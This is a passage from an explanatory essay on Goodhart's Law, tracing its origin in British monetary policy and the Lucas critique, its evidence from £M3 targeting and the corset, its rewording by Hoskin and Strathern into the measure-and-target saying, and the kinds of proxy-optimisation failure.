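| 0 | y = 0.5m(t) | 5 | 0 |

The public and the firms behave the same way in all three rows, and only the central bank's past behavior differs. Yet an economist using the last row would predict five times as much extra output as one using the first.

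In Lucas's model, even the coefficient a depends on policy. When a producer sees the price of her product rise, she can't tell at once whether all prices are rising or only hers. She has no reason to produce more if all prices are rising, so she has to judge from experience how much of the rise is a real gain. If the general price level and relative prices have had equal variance, she treats half of an unexpected rise as real. If an erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level, she treats only a quarter of it as real, and her output responds half as much as before. An economist who wants coefficients that will survive a change of policy therefore has to start from something more basic, such as the producer's willingness to work more now and less later.

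The old estimates can also understate a policy's effect. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how taxes affect investment, treating every tax change as permanent. Lucas considered a tax credit on machinery purchases that lasts one year and is then unavailable for about five. A firm that knows this has a strong reason to bring its purchases forward. On his assumptions, the credit would raise investment about four and a half times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied, though he thought the figure would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

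### How the two differ

In *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, Sumner calls the law "sort of a humorous riff on the Lucas Critique". The two overlap, but Goodhart says he was generalising from a pattern in the data, without any deeper analysis. Lucas started from a theory of how people make decisions and drew a conclusion about statistics from it.

Lucas therefore supplies one possible mechanism that Goodhart left out, which is that people change their behaviour because their expectations change. This fits the Phillips curve well, since workers who expect higher inflation will ask for higher wages. It is less useful for British M3, because the main change was that banks could now offer better interest on deposits. A company did not need to revise its view of the future to move £1 million to the bank that paid the most. Lucas's examples are all about expectations, but his general argument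 can also cover the M3 case, since he assumed that people do what is best for them in their situation, and the reform changed that situation.

Goodhart argues in the encyclopedia entry that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is "rather more general" because it also covers the authorities. A central bank that has announced a target wants to be seen to meet it, so it may adjust its own behaviour to produce the right figure, or ignore the banks' manipulation of the figure, and then claim success. Lucas's argument is about how the public responds to the government, and it doesn't cover officials who manipulate their own results. Goodhart had seen something similar at first hand with the corset, when he told the Governors that such controls would have a mainly cosmetic effect.

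The 1975 sentence leaves room for this, since it doesn't mention who causes the collapse. But the point about officials is a later addition that nothing in the original wording suggests. Goodhart's summary of the Lucas critique also makes it sound more like his law than it is. He describes people who change their behaviour because they now have an incentive to meet a target. The workers, firms and consumers in Lucas's examples have no target to meet and are only trying to make good decisions for themselves.

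The critique also covers many cases that the law does not, so neither idea is a special case of the other. In the money example, suppose the central bank changes ρ from 0.8 to 0.5 for political reasons, without knowing about the estimated equation. The coefficient on the previous period's money growth still moves from −0.4 to −0.25. Nobody has put pressure on the regularity for control purposes, so Goodhart's 1975 sentence does not apply. Lucas's critique requires only a change in policy that people come to understand.

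The warning in the Bank's 1970 study, which Steele quotes to explain Goodhart's Law, is closer to Lucas's critique than to Goodhart's 1975 sentence, because it requires only a change of policy and leaves open the direction and size of the effect. But it lacks Lucas's explanation, so it gives no way to work out how the relationship would change. Lucas wrote that most of his own argument was already implicit in the work of Friedman and two other economists, John Muth and Frank Knight.

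The greatest practical difference is in the remedy. Steele calls Goodhart's Law the more pessimistic of the two and suspects that Goodhart exaggerated for effect. The law contains no advice except, perhaps, to distrust statistical regularities. Lucas thought that if people understand a change of policy in advance, the old equation gives "a correctibly incorrect forecast". In the money example, an economist who knows that a is 0.5 and that the new policy will have a ρ of 0.5 can replace the −0.4 with −0.25 before the policy begins.

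The correction works only if the government follows a fairly simple rule and the public knows the rule. Lucas saw no prospect of forecasting the effects of policies that a government makes up as it goes along or that work by fooling people. Britain in 1971 met neither condition very well. The reform replaced a whole set of rules at once, and no one had experience of banks competing without the cartel.

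Goodhart later worked on a remedy like Lucas's. Hennessy and Goodhart consider a statistician who predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, from information that applicants can distort at a cost. In the simplest case, the statistician uses one piece of information, x, and each unit of x adds β to the applicant's score. If inflating x by a costs an applicant ca²/2, the applicant's best choice is a = β/c. If β = 2 and c = 4, every applicant inflates x by 0.5, and every score is too high by 1.

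A statistician who ignores this will make consistently wrong predictions, but one who anticipates it can subtract 1 from every score and predict as well as before. The applicants all keep distorting their information, because anyone who reported honestly would score 1 below an identical applicant who did not. Each ends up 0.5 worse off than if nobody had distorted. In this model, pressure shifts the regularity by a known amount but never makes it collapse, which is a much milder result than the law of 1975 would suggest.

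It works only if the statistician knows the cost of distortion and that cost is the same for everyone. If some applicants can inflate x at a lower cost than others, a high score may indicate either a good borrower or someone who is good at inflating scores. Subtracting the same amount from everybody cannot separate the two. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik in which differences between people make it impossible to remove the error completely.

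## Did later monetary targets bear the law out?

British governments set targets for broad money from 1976 until 1987. Those years test Goodhart's 1975 sentence better than the early 1970s do, because officials were now openly trying to control broad money. If the sentence is right, the link between broad money and national income should have weakened, and by more than the links between national income and measures of money that nobody was trying to control.

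### How officials tried to control £M3

The method that Hotson describes did not use a demand-for-money equation. Officials divided the growth of £M3 into its "counterparts", the transactions that add sterling deposits to the banking system or remove them:

change in £M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold to the public + bank lending + flows from abroad

Suppose the government spends £9 billion more than it collects in taxes. The people it pays put the money in their bank accounts, so deposits rise by £9 billion. Savers then buy £6 billion of government bonds (gilts), and deposits fall by that amount. Banks lend £5 billion, which appears in the borrowers' accounts, and £1 billion flows abroad. Overall, £M3 rises by £7 billion.

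Like MV = PY, this is an accounting identity, so it always holds. Officials could use it to identify ways to slow £M3, such as selling more gilts or raising interest rates to discourage borrowing, but not to predict how slower growth of £M3 would affect inflation.

Policymakers had other reasons for wanting a target. Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor, published the first targets largely to calm the financial markets during a sterling crisis. He recalled that the Bank of England and the Treasury had worked to undisclosed targets since 1973. Hotson calls the system a "conceit" for restraining government spending. Gordon Richardson, the Governor of the Bank, wanted targets to provide a "framework of stability", as he said in a lecture the Bank printed as *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978).

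The early results were fairly good. According to quarterly figures in Hansard (1979), £M3 rose by £2.8 billion in the year to April 1977, when the top of the target range was £4.9 billion. It rose by £6.3 billion the following year, against a ceiling of £5.2 billion, and by £5.0 billion the year after, against a ceiling of £5.5 billion.

The Conservative government elected in 1979 relied much more on the targets. Its Medium-Term Financial Strategy of March 1980 set a range of 7 to 11 per cent for the first year, falling by one point a year. The growth rates below come from Hansard (1991) and cover financial years, which do not match the target periods exactly.

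| Financial year | Range planned in 1980 | Range finally set | Growth of £M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 7–11% | 17.9% |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 6–10% | 14.7% |
| 1982–83 | 5–9% | 8–12% | 11.8% |
| 1983–84 | 4–8% | 7–11% | 8.0% |

Over the four years £M3 grew by 63 per cent, although the original plan allowed at most 44 per cent. Growth in 1982–83 fell within the target range only because the government had raised the range by three percentage points.

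Yet nominal income growth halved, from 20 per cent in 1979–80 to 10 per cent in 1981–82, according to an internal HM Treasury paper. Inflation fell from 17 per cent to 4 per cent by 1984–85. The pound had risen sharply and the economy was in recession, so monetary policy looked tight by every sign except £M3.

In July 1980 the government cut the Bank's lending rate from 17 to 16 per cent, although £M3 was far above its range, and in November to 14 per cent. Hotson reports that Richardson justified this by saying that if you see frost on the trees but the garden thermometer reads warm, you conclude that the thermometer is broken.

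Hotson reckons that rigid targeting had lasted less than a year. Ministers kept publishing target ranges but increasingly set interest rates by looking at the exchange rate, so they put much less pressure on £M3 than a decade of targets would imply.

The government dropped its £M3 target gradually. It suspended the target in October 1985, and £M3 grew by 16.7 per cent in 1985–86. In the 1986 Budget (Hansard, *Monetary policy*), the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, cited financial "innovation and liberalisation" and chose a much higher range of 11 to 15 per cent. According to Hansard (1987), £M3 grew by 19 per cent, and the 1987 Budget set no target for broad money.

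### What was there to collapse?

No usable equation for M3 had replaced the one that failed after 1971, so Hotson's account suggests that there was no statistical regularity left for the targets to destroy.

That goes a little too far, because the policy still depended on an assumption about velocity. Labour's targets were meant to keep money growing slightly more slowly than nominal income. If income is growing by 15 per cent a year and the authorities hold money growth to 12 per cent, income growth has to slow unless velocity rises to make up the difference.

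In the 1980s velocity fell instead. In 1981–82 nominal income grew by about 10 per cent and £M3 by 14.7 per cent, so velocity fell by about 4 per cent in one year. The stockbrokers L. Messel & Co. later argued that £M3 and income had not diverged wildly. A Treasury official replied that monetary targets depend on predictable velocity, and that nobody had predicted this fall.

The link between £M3 and national income clearly failed in the 1980s, but it had not been a well-established regularity before the published targets began in 1976. Richardson said in his lecture that £M3 had grown by about 10 per cent in each year from 1974 to 1976, well below the growth of national income, so velocity must have been rising quickly.

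### The corset

The best evidence that control itself did some of the damage comes from the corset, a penalty on fast-growing deposits. The Bank of England imposed it three times, first between December 1973 and February 1975, again between November 1976 and August 1977, and finally between June 1978 and June 1980. The Bank's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, explains how it worked.

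A bank that exceeded its limit had to deposit money with the Bank of England without interest. Once it was more than 5 per cent over, it had to deposit half of any further excess. If such a bank took in another £1 million at 15 per cent interest, it would pay the depositor £150,000 a year but could lend only £500,000, so it would have to charge 30 per cent to break even.

Banks could do the same business more cheaply. The company that wanted to borrow issued a bill, which is a promise to pay on a fixed date. The bank guaranteed the bill for a fee, and an investor bought it instead of making a deposit. The company got its £1 million, and the investor held something about as safe and as easy to sell as a certificate of deposit. But the bank had taken no deposit, so the transaction added nothing to £M3.

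The Bank called this the bill leak and could measure it. Bills held outside the banks rose from £350 million to £500 million during the first corset and from £320 million to £430 million during the second. They fell to £150 million in early 1978, when no corset was in force, then climbed to nearly £2,700 million by the middle of 1980. After the scheme ended, they dropped below £500 million.

Neither deregulation nor chance easily explains this pattern, because the bills increased each time the control was on and shrank each time it was off. The pattern also casts some doubt on the early success of the targets. £M3 finished the 1978–79 target year £563 million below its ceiling, but bills outside the banks had risen by £560 million between the first and third quarters of 1978. With the bills included, there may have been no margin. But in 1976–77, £M3 was £2.1 billion below its ceiling, far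 more than bills outside the banks could account for.

After the corset ended in June 1980, £M3 grew by over 5 per cent in one month and by over 7 per cent in three. In the first month private deposits rose by £3,000 million, while the bill leak fell by only £1,000 million. Some of the remaining increase was business coming back from banks abroad, and some was new lending, but the Bank could not tell how much. A wider aggregate that already included the bills grew more slowly but still very fast, by over 4 per cent in the three months, so the end of the corset does not explain the whole overshoot.

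The corset meets the four-part test better than anything else in the British record. The growth of bank deposits had been a reasonable guide to the growth of credit, but became a worse one because the authorities restricted it. The Bank drew a general conclusion close to Goodhart's, doubting that any definition of money would be free of close substitutes if the authorities restricted it directly.

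However, the relationship did not completely collapse. Analysts could see the bill leak in published figures and added it back to £M3. This became much harder after October 1979, when the government abolished exchange controls and British residents could freely deposit and borrow abroad. The Bank also judged that the scheme had largely contained the banks' competition for large deposits, which was more than Goodhart had expected.

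After 1980 officials relied on "overfunding", selling more government debt than the government needed to borrow. Selling an extra £1 billion of gilts takes £1 billion out of £M3 even if banks lend as much as before. Overfunding is a good example of the behaviour Goodhart later added to his law, in which the authorities adjust their own actions to produce the right figure. HM Treasury noted in a paper on the 1986 strategy that the government had given up overfunding and let £M3 run well above its range for 1985–86.

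### Formal tests

Few economists have tested the law by name. Evans (1985) examined the American case in *Money, Output and Goodhart's Law*. Twenty years later, that was still the most recent title in EconLit, an index of economic research, to mention the law. Goodhart (2006) asked whether the law could help explain inflation in the euro area and the criticism of the European Central Bank's strategy, which gave money growth a prominent role.

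Takeda and Ueda (2005), who did the EconLit search in *Uncovering the Goodhart's Law*, studied Japan. The Bank of Japan began to publish forecasts of money growth in the 1970s and treated money as an intermediate target. Takeda and Ueda used quarterly data from 1968 to mid-1995 to estimate how the bank set its interest rate in response to expected inflation and money growth, allowing for a switch between two regimes. Money growth had a clear effect on the interest rate in one regime, which they took to be the one with a monetary target, and almost no effect in the other.

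They then put this behaviour into a model economy in which households need cash for some of their purchases, and calculated how velocity would move. The standard deviation of velocity was 0.19 with the two regimes, the same as in the real data, but only 0.03 with an unchanging rule. They concluded that the evidence "weakly" suggests that Goodhart's Law holds in Japan.

Even "weakly" may be generous. The model's average velocity is 1.91, when the true figure was 1.17, and it misses the long decline in Japanese velocity. The identification of the targeting regime is also a problem, because the interest rate in that regime was *lower* when money grew faster. A central bank trying to hold money down would normally raise its interest rate then.

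The larger problem is that the model compares a policy that changes with one that doesn't. This is closer to a test of the Lucas critique, because velocity in the model would respond to a change of regime whether or not anyone was trying to control money. A better test of Goodhart's claim would compare an aggregate that the authorities tried to control with a similar one they left alone. Takeda and Ueda also acknowledge that Japan began to deregulate interest rates in 1985, which may explain why velocity became unpredictable around 1990.

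### Does a failed equation mean a failed link?

Mervyn King, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, thought that economists had drawn the wrong lesson from equations of this kind. He made the case at a 2001 conference in Goodhart's honour, in a lecture that the Bank published the following year. Central bankers had almost stopped talking about money, and the Bank's Governor had mentioned it once in his last 29 speeches. But when King compared countries, he found a correlation of 0.99 between money growth and inflation over the thirty years from 1968 to 1998, and a much weaker one over a single year.

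To explain the difference, King's team built a small model of an economy in which money always had the same effect on inflation. They ran it for 10,000 simulated quarters at a time, varying the size and persistence of the random shocks, and then estimated the effect of money on inflation as an economist would from real data. The estimates came out positive, negative or close to zero, depending on the shocks, even though the underlying link had not changed.

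This shows that an estimated relationship can break down even when nobody has tried to exploit it or changed their behaviour, so a failed equation is weak evidence that control caused the failure. King also argued that money had not really left the models. Central banks now described policy in terms of interest rates, but higher inflation still went with faster money growth in the long run.

Cendejas, writing after the inflation of 2021 and 2022, supports part of this with a hundred years of American data, in which velocity soon returns to its average after a change.

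The long-run link would not have helped Healey or Lawson much, however. A Chancellor cannot use a correlation across countries with very different rates of inflation to decide whether £M3 should grow by 8 or 12 per cent next year. That decision depends on the short-run relationship, which kept failing. King's claim that money governs inflation over decades is therefore compatible with Goodhart's claim that a central bank cannot use money to guide policy from year to year.

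### Control or deregulation?

King also repeated Gerald Bouey's remark that the aggregates had abandoned the central bankers. Bouey's country, Canada, is in one respect a better case for the law than Britain. Hotson recalls that the Canadians and the Swiss preferred to target narrow money because they had found reasonably stable equations for it, so Canada had a regularity that targeting could break. But Bouey's remark does not explain why the aggregates failed, and a comparison of the British aggregates suggests that targeting was not the main reason.

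M1 is the most useful comparison, because for years the authorities did not try to control it. In *A transactions demand for money*, a 1978 Bank study, Coghlan estimated equations for M1 on data from 1964 onwards, adding a year at a time up to 1976. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that people adjust their money holdings at the same speed to changes in income, prices and interest rates. Coghlan let the speeds differ, and found a relationship that stayed reasonably stable as he added the data from the 1970s.

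So far the record fits the account in *Goodhart's law*, where the worst breakdown is in the aggregate the central bank has chosen. M3 had failed and the neglected M1 had held up. But Coghlan explained this differently. He doubted that anyone had identified a stable equation for M1 before 1971, because the data from the 1960s varied too little. He therefore thought it misleading, at least for M1, to talk of stability followed by breakdown.

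Then M1 failed as well. When the Bank economist John Trundle updated the equations in 1982, he found them "useless for policy". Hotson attributes this to structural changes, including the spread of interest-bearing current accounts. M1 had no target until that year's Budget, according to the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1982), so the target can hardly have caused the failure.

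The opposite happened with M0, which consists mostly of notes and coin. The government gave it a target in 1984, and HM Treasury said in a briefing, apparently from 1987, that M0 had kept a stable relationship with nominal income. The government set a new range for M0 of 2 to 6 per cent in the 1987 Budget speech (Hansard, 1987). The Treasury was defending its own policy, which makes it a less reliable judge, and three years is a short test, but the relationship had not obviously broken down.

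| Aggregate | British target | Relationship with income |
|---|---|---|
| £M3 | From 1976, dropped in 1987 | Velocity fell unexpectedly in the 1980s |
| M1 | From 1982, dropped in 1984 | Reasonably stable on data to 1976, useless for policy by 1982 |
| M0 | From 1984 | Still stable in 1987, according to the Treasury |

A better way to separate the failures from the success is by whether banks were free to compete for the money in question, since having a target does not distinguish them. £M3 and M1 both include deposits on which banks could begin to pay more interest, whereas banknotes pay none.

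Competition for mortgages could inflate £M3. When a building society lent £20,000 to a house buyer, it paid out money that was already in a bank, and £M3 did not change. When a bank made the same loan, it created a new deposit. Bank lending for house purchase rose from £2.5 billion in May 1980 to £4.7 billion in November 1981, and building societies would otherwise have made some of those loans.

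The breakdown of £M3 is therefore well documented, but deregulation explains most of it at least as well as control does. The two causes are also partly connected. Richardson said that the old lending ceilings had been losing their effect before the Bank abolished them in 1971. The corset ended in 1980 partly because banks abroad could take any business it kept out of London. In both cases the authorities deregulated after people had found ways round the controls, so the controls indirectly caused some of the damage that deregulation did to the statistics.

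## How did a remark about money become a saying about measures and targets?

The saying about measures and targets came from two scholars outside economics. Keith Hoskin, who studied the history of accounting, published a version in 1996 while explaining the origins of accountability. Marilyn Strathern gave it its present form a year later, when she was complaining about what accountability was doing to universities.

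### Hoskin and Strathern

Hoskin's chapter, "The 'awful idea of accountability'", takes its title from a phrase used in Britain around 1800. He gave Goodhart's Law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and wrote that people were coming to recognise it, ruefully, as "one of the overriding laws of our times". He argued that the law seemed inescapable because it followed from accountability, which he considered a modern invention. He presented the wording as if it were already familiar, so he may not have coined it.

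The argument built on earlier work in which Hoskin and Macve used Michel Foucault's theory of power and knowledge to explain why accounting matters so much in modern society, starting from the medieval invention of double-entry book-keeping. According to Strathern's summary of the 1996 chapter, accountability arose from the combination of written examinations with numerical marks and a habit of confusing "is" with "ought". For example, an average mark of 60 describes how last year's students did, but if a college makes 60 the standard for next year, it also becomes the mark students ought to get.

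Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, applied this history to the British universities of her day, which faced growing national scrutiny of their teaching, research and administration. She argued that such audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes her argument at length. She went back to a Cambridge proposal of 1792 to mark every answer numerically, so that the examiners could name a best candidate. Two centuries later, the universities themselves were being examined. Teaching inspectors looked at a department's procedures rather than at what its students knew. The national research assessment did judge research, but it also gave credit for a good "research culture", which Strathern compared to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils.

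Three years later, in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, Strathern (2000) wrote that audits seem to test how productive academics are, but that "everyone knows" they really test how amenable academics are to auditing.

Strathern's famous sentence appears in a discussion of the history of examinations, and she illustrated it with degree results. She wrote it in her own voice, then added that Hoskin calls this Goodhart's Law, after Goodhart's observation that controls on money led people to invent other devices. Her fifteen references include Hoskin's chapter but nothing by Goodhart, so she seems to have taken the idea and its name from Hoskin and improved his wording.

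### How Goodhart got the credit

Strathern did not claim that Goodhart had written the sentence. But she and Hoskin had both attached his name to the idea, and later writers often left out the steps between his statement and her wording. On his Cambridge web page, however, McIntyre gave Goodhart's own statement first, then explained that Strathern, following Hoskin, had restated it "more succinctly and more generally".

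The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, says Goodhart proposed the adage himself while he was at the Bank of England. Huw van Steenis (2026) still described him as famous for the measure-and-target saying, but added that it reflects only a small part of his work. That column, *دروس من مدرسة تشارلز جودهارت الاقتصادية*, was written for the *Financial Times* and carried in Arabic by Al Bayan. Alison Wolf, a professor who writes about education, credits Goodhart with a different sentence, "Any measure used for control becomes unreliable". Her explanation is that people, unlike beams, don't lie still while someone measures them.

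The journalist Peter Kellner (1997), in *Hit-and-miss affair*, used similar wording in the same year as Strathern, but apparently came to it by a different route. He was writing about the new Labour government's targets for schools, such as 80 per cent of 11-year-olds reaching the expected level in English by 2002, and he mentioned neither Hoskin nor Strathern. He wrote that Goodhart had shown that good economic indicators "tended to misbehave" after governments adopted them as policy targets. Kellner could move directly from the money supply to examination results because ministers had used the word "target" for both.

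| Source | What fails | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart, 1975 | Any observed statistical regularity | Someone puts pressure on it for control | Tends to collapse |
| Hoskin, 1996 | Every measure | It becomes a target | Becomes a bad measure |
| Strathern, 1997 | A measure | It becomes a target | Ceases to be a good measure |
| Kellner, 1997 | Good economic indicators | Governments adopt them as policy targets | Tended to misbehave |
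| Wolf | Any measure | Someone uses it for control | Becomes unreliable |

### Three substitutions

Between 1975 and 1997 "regularity" became "measure", "control" became "target", and "collapse" became "ceases to be good".

The change to "measure" did most to help the law spread, because it made the law apply to people like head teachers and hospital managers, who all have figures to report but have rarely estimated an equation. However, the new wording mentions only one quantity, while the original was about the relationship between two. Statisticians counted £M3 properly throughout the 1980s, but its link with national income broke down. Someone who knew only the saying would look for the fault in how £M3 was counted.

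"Target" is closer to what Goodhart meant, since his later account of the law is all about monetary targets. The word also usefully draws attention to people with a reason to push the figure up, because a target usually comes with someone who must meet it. But it leaves out control without a target, such as the ring restrictions in Steele's example, where nobody has to reach a particular number of ring sales. It also makes the law sound like an objection to targets as such.

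With "ceases to be good", the saying can cover a measure that merely gets worse, which is how most of them fail, but it loses a definite test. An economist can check whether a regularity has collapsed by comparing forecast errors before and after, as Hacche did with M3. Checking whether a measure is still good requires first knowing what it is supposed to be good for. The new wording also drops "tend", so it reads as a claim about what always happens rather than what usually happens.

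Strathern's own example shows how much a measure's usefulness depends on its purpose. A 2.1 is an upper second-class degree, the second-highest class in Britain. She wrote that the more a 2.1 becomes an expectation, the poorer it becomes "as a discriminator of individual performances".

Suppose five candidates score 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85 out of 100, and a 2.1 requires 60. Three of them get one, so an employer can use it to distinguish the stronger candidates from the weaker ones. The college then makes a 2.1 the target for everybody and coaches all five until each loses only a fifth as many marks as before. The scores become 89, 91, 93, 95 and 97, and all five get a 2.1.

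The order has not changed, so an employer could try using the marks instead, but marks always contain some luck. If luck moves each score by about 3 marks either way (a standard deviation of 3), the two weakest candidates would originally have come out in the wrong order in about 1 in 100 examinations. After the coaching, only 2 marks separate them, and they would do so in about 32 in 100.

Nobody has cheated, and it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong. If the coaching taught the subject, the students know more, and the rise in the average from 65 to 93 reflects this. The examination is still a good measure of what they know, but it has become a poor way to choose between them. If the coaching taught only how to answer that examination's questions, the examination is now poor for both purposes. The saying does not distinguish these cases, although a college would welcome the first and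 want to investigate the second.

Kellner's article includes a related case from a 1997 report by Carol Fitz-Gibbon and Peter Tymms of Durham University. If the main figure for a secondary school is the number of pupils with five or more grades from A to C, teachers have reason to concentrate on pupils heading for Ds. Raising one of them to a C can improve the figure, but raising another pupil from a G to an E does not, however much that pupil has learned. The figure then becomes a worse guide to how well the school teaches all its pupils, even if every grade is accurate.

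### A version that stayed statistical

Some who generalised the law still wrote about statistical regularities. In the early 2000s Jón Daníelsson, an economist who studies financial risk, restated it as "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes". He added a corollary for banking: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

A bank's risk model uses past prices to estimate how much the bank might lose on a bad day. Suppose a bank owns £100 million of shares, its model estimates a bad day's loss at 2 per cent, and its regulator limits the estimated loss to £2 million. The bank is exactly at its limit. If markets become more volatile and the estimate doubles to 4 per cent, the bank has to sell half its shares.

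One bank can sell without much effect on the market. If every large bank uses a similar model under the same rule, they all sell at once, prices fall further, and the next risk estimate is even higher. The model was estimated on data from years when banks did not all have to sell together, so even if no bank manipulates its figures, the model understates the danger in the conditions the regulator cares about.

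Daníelsson widened "control" to "policy", so his version applies well beyond monetary policy, but its subject is still Goodhart's, a relationship between two quantities. He also dropped the word "tend".

### The h-index

A study of scientists' citation records is one of the few to track a popular metric, the h-index, getting worse over a long period. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which she has h papers with at least h citations each. If her five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations, her h-index is 4. Universities and funding bodies use it in hiring, promotion and grant decisions.

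In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) studied 1,000 highly cited researchers from each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. They collected the researchers' publications from the databases Scopus and Google Scholar. The Scopus data alone covered 1.3 million articles and 102 million citations. They used 1,848 awards and honours, from Nobel Prizes to membership of national academies, as a separate sign of reputation, though about three-quarters of the researchers had none.

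For each year they ranked the researchers by h-index and by number of awards, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when the rankings agree on the order of every pair of people and 0 when they agree as often as they disagree. Without ties, a tau of 0.34 would mean the rankings agree on 67 per cent of pairs.

In the Scopus data for physics, tau stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. Physics was an extreme case, and the average tau across all the fields and both databases fell less, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead. The average tau fell from 0.32 for predictions from 2004 to 0.24 for those from 2014.

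Others have cited this as an example of Goodhart's Law, and the timing fits, but Koltun and Hafner point to changes in authorship. Large physics consortia list every member as an author of every paper. If 3,000 people sign 100 papers that each collect 100 citations, all 3,000 have an h-index of at least 100, and no prize committee will honour them all. For the highly cited physicists in the study, the average number of co-authors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. Physicists would probably have formed these consortia even if Hirsch had never published his index, because the experiments need thousands of people.

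Giant consortia don't fully explain the fall in tau, which was still strong when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors. Some of the remaining growth in author lists could be a response to the index, which gives each co-author full credit for a paper, but the study can't show how much. Awards also tend to come late in a career, so some newly prominent scientists may not have received theirs yet.

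Comparing the h-index with other indices doesn't settle the cause either. Total citations and several similar measures also became less effective, though employers pay attention to some of those too. The measure that stayed effective was h-frac, which divides each paper's citations among its authors before calculating the index. Its average tau was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. Goodhart's law would predict this, because hardly anyone was hiring by h-frac. But dividing by the number of authors also removes the effect of long author lists, whatever made them long. The study supports three of the four parts of the 1975 sentence, but not the causal one.

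It also illustrates the 1975 sentence better than it illustrates the saying. The h-index still counts what it always counted, but its relationship with awards, another observed quantity, weakened. Nobody could have measured that decline without the awards data.

### Can the saying be right?

Dan Davies thinks the saying about measures and targets does not hold, at least as it stands. In *goodhart as epistemologist* he calls the move from "statistical regularity" to "measure" a "very interesting slip", and he gives thermostats and smallpox as examples where a targeted measure stays good. He thinks Goodhart's point was about policy based on proxies for the "internal states of complex systems", which nobody can observe directly. His remedy is to target the thing you care about. He would call "teaching to the test" a failure to test for the outcomes you want.

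Davies's account contains two small historical errors. It treats national income and prices as hidden in 1975, but statisticians published both after a delay. It also names M0 as the aggregate that broke down, when it was M3. Neither error weakens the objection to the saying. If the saying means that every measure goes bad when someone targets it, a working thermostat is a counterexample, because the temperature reading it targets stays accurate.

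The 1975 sentence has counterexamples of its own, though. Noah Smith, an economics writer quoted in Unintended Consequences, calls it "obviously false" because of hand-washing. People who washed their hands more had less infectious disease, governments used that regularity to promote hand-washing, and the correlation survived. Goodhart can reply that he wrote only that a regularity will "tend" to collapse. Strathern can make a similar reply, because she treats the 2.1 as a matter of degree in her next sentence, writing that "the more" people expect it, "the poorer" it becomes. Most people who quote her leave that sentence out.

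A better defence is that measurement itself depends on a regularity between the reading and the thing being measured. A thermometer measures temperature only because the liquid in it rises when the air gets warmer. If people can change the reading without changing the thing being measured, a target gives them a reason to do so, and the regularity weakens. Read this way, the saying applies the 1975 sentence to a case where one of the two quantities is hard to observe.

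This also explains Davies's counterexample. A thermostat can raise the reading only by heating the air around the thermometer, whereas a person whose pay depended on the reading could hold a match under it. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) reports that hospital staff do something similar by keeping patients in ambulances, where the official waiting time has not yet begun. If a patient spends three hours in the ambulance and three in the emergency department, the hospital records a wait of three hours instead of six.

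Davies answers this in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, where he accepts that a direct measure may be inaccurate but regards that as a different problem from Goodhart's Law. He goes too far when he adds that measures of inputs and outputs "can't be gamed". One of his readers pointed out that a central bank answerable for consumer prices should not also compile the price index, and that the index is an indirect and imperfect measure of inflation. Another doubted that anyone can test for what we want from education. If no one can, advising a school to target the goal itself doesn't help, because the school will have to use some proxy.

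The defence works for examinations and hospital waits, where the people under pressure can influence the measurement. It doesn't work for the thermostat, so the saying is a valid warning about certain measures but not a law that applies to all of them.

Goodhart seems never to have shared Davies's objection. In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he writes that Strathern "restated the same concept". This is good evidence that he does not mind the saying, but weaker evidence that the two sentences mean the same thing, because he wrote the entry decades later and has misquoted his own sentence elsewhere.

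Goodhart was surprised that anyone took his "semi-jocular statement" seriously, and he had not expected it to come into regular use. He thinks it caught on partly because it seemed simpler than the Lucas critique. He writes that it was raised into a serious part of the social sciences, adding in brackets "not by me".

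## By what mechanisms does optimising a proxy fail, and when does it do harm?

The proxy principle holds that optimising a stand-in for a goal tends to make it a worse measure of that goal. It does not cover why this happens or whether it harms anyone. The goal may keep improving even as the proxy becomes a poor measure of it, or the goal may be ruined while the proxy keeps rising. The outcome depends mostly on the kind of error between the proxy and the goal, and on how hard someone optimises the proxy.

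### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law. Regressional failure happens because an imperfect score reflects luck as well as what it is meant to measure. An employer who hires the top scorers on a programming test will get some people who guessed well that day along with able programmers, so the hires' average ability will be lower than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact proxy.

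Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where nobody had checked its relationship to the goal. The original observers may have used a simplified version of the relationship that was close enough in the range they saw. If a goal equals x − 0.01x² and the proxy is x, the two nearly agree up to x = 10, where the goal is 9. But the goal peaks at 25 when x is 50 and falls to zero when x reaches 100. Alternatively, the relationship itself may change outside the observed range. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule based on measurements from low masts fails higher up.

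In causal failure, the regulator's own action changes the relationship. An engineer who relies on past wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. His measurements were correct, but building the windmills made his model wrong. A teacher who simply raises her pupils' marks causes the same kind of failure, because the marks no longer depend on what the pupils know.

Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own aims. As an example, Manheim and Garrabrant cite, with some doubt, the story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

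Goodhart's 1975 sentence is closest to the causal variant, since he blamed the collapse on the pressure for control. Steele's wedding ring example fits this variant well, because the government acts on ring sales but not on the couples' decisions. The bill leak under the corset was adversarial, because when the Bank of England limited deposits, the banks moved the business into bills for their own profit. Goodhart's wording covers both cases. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed".

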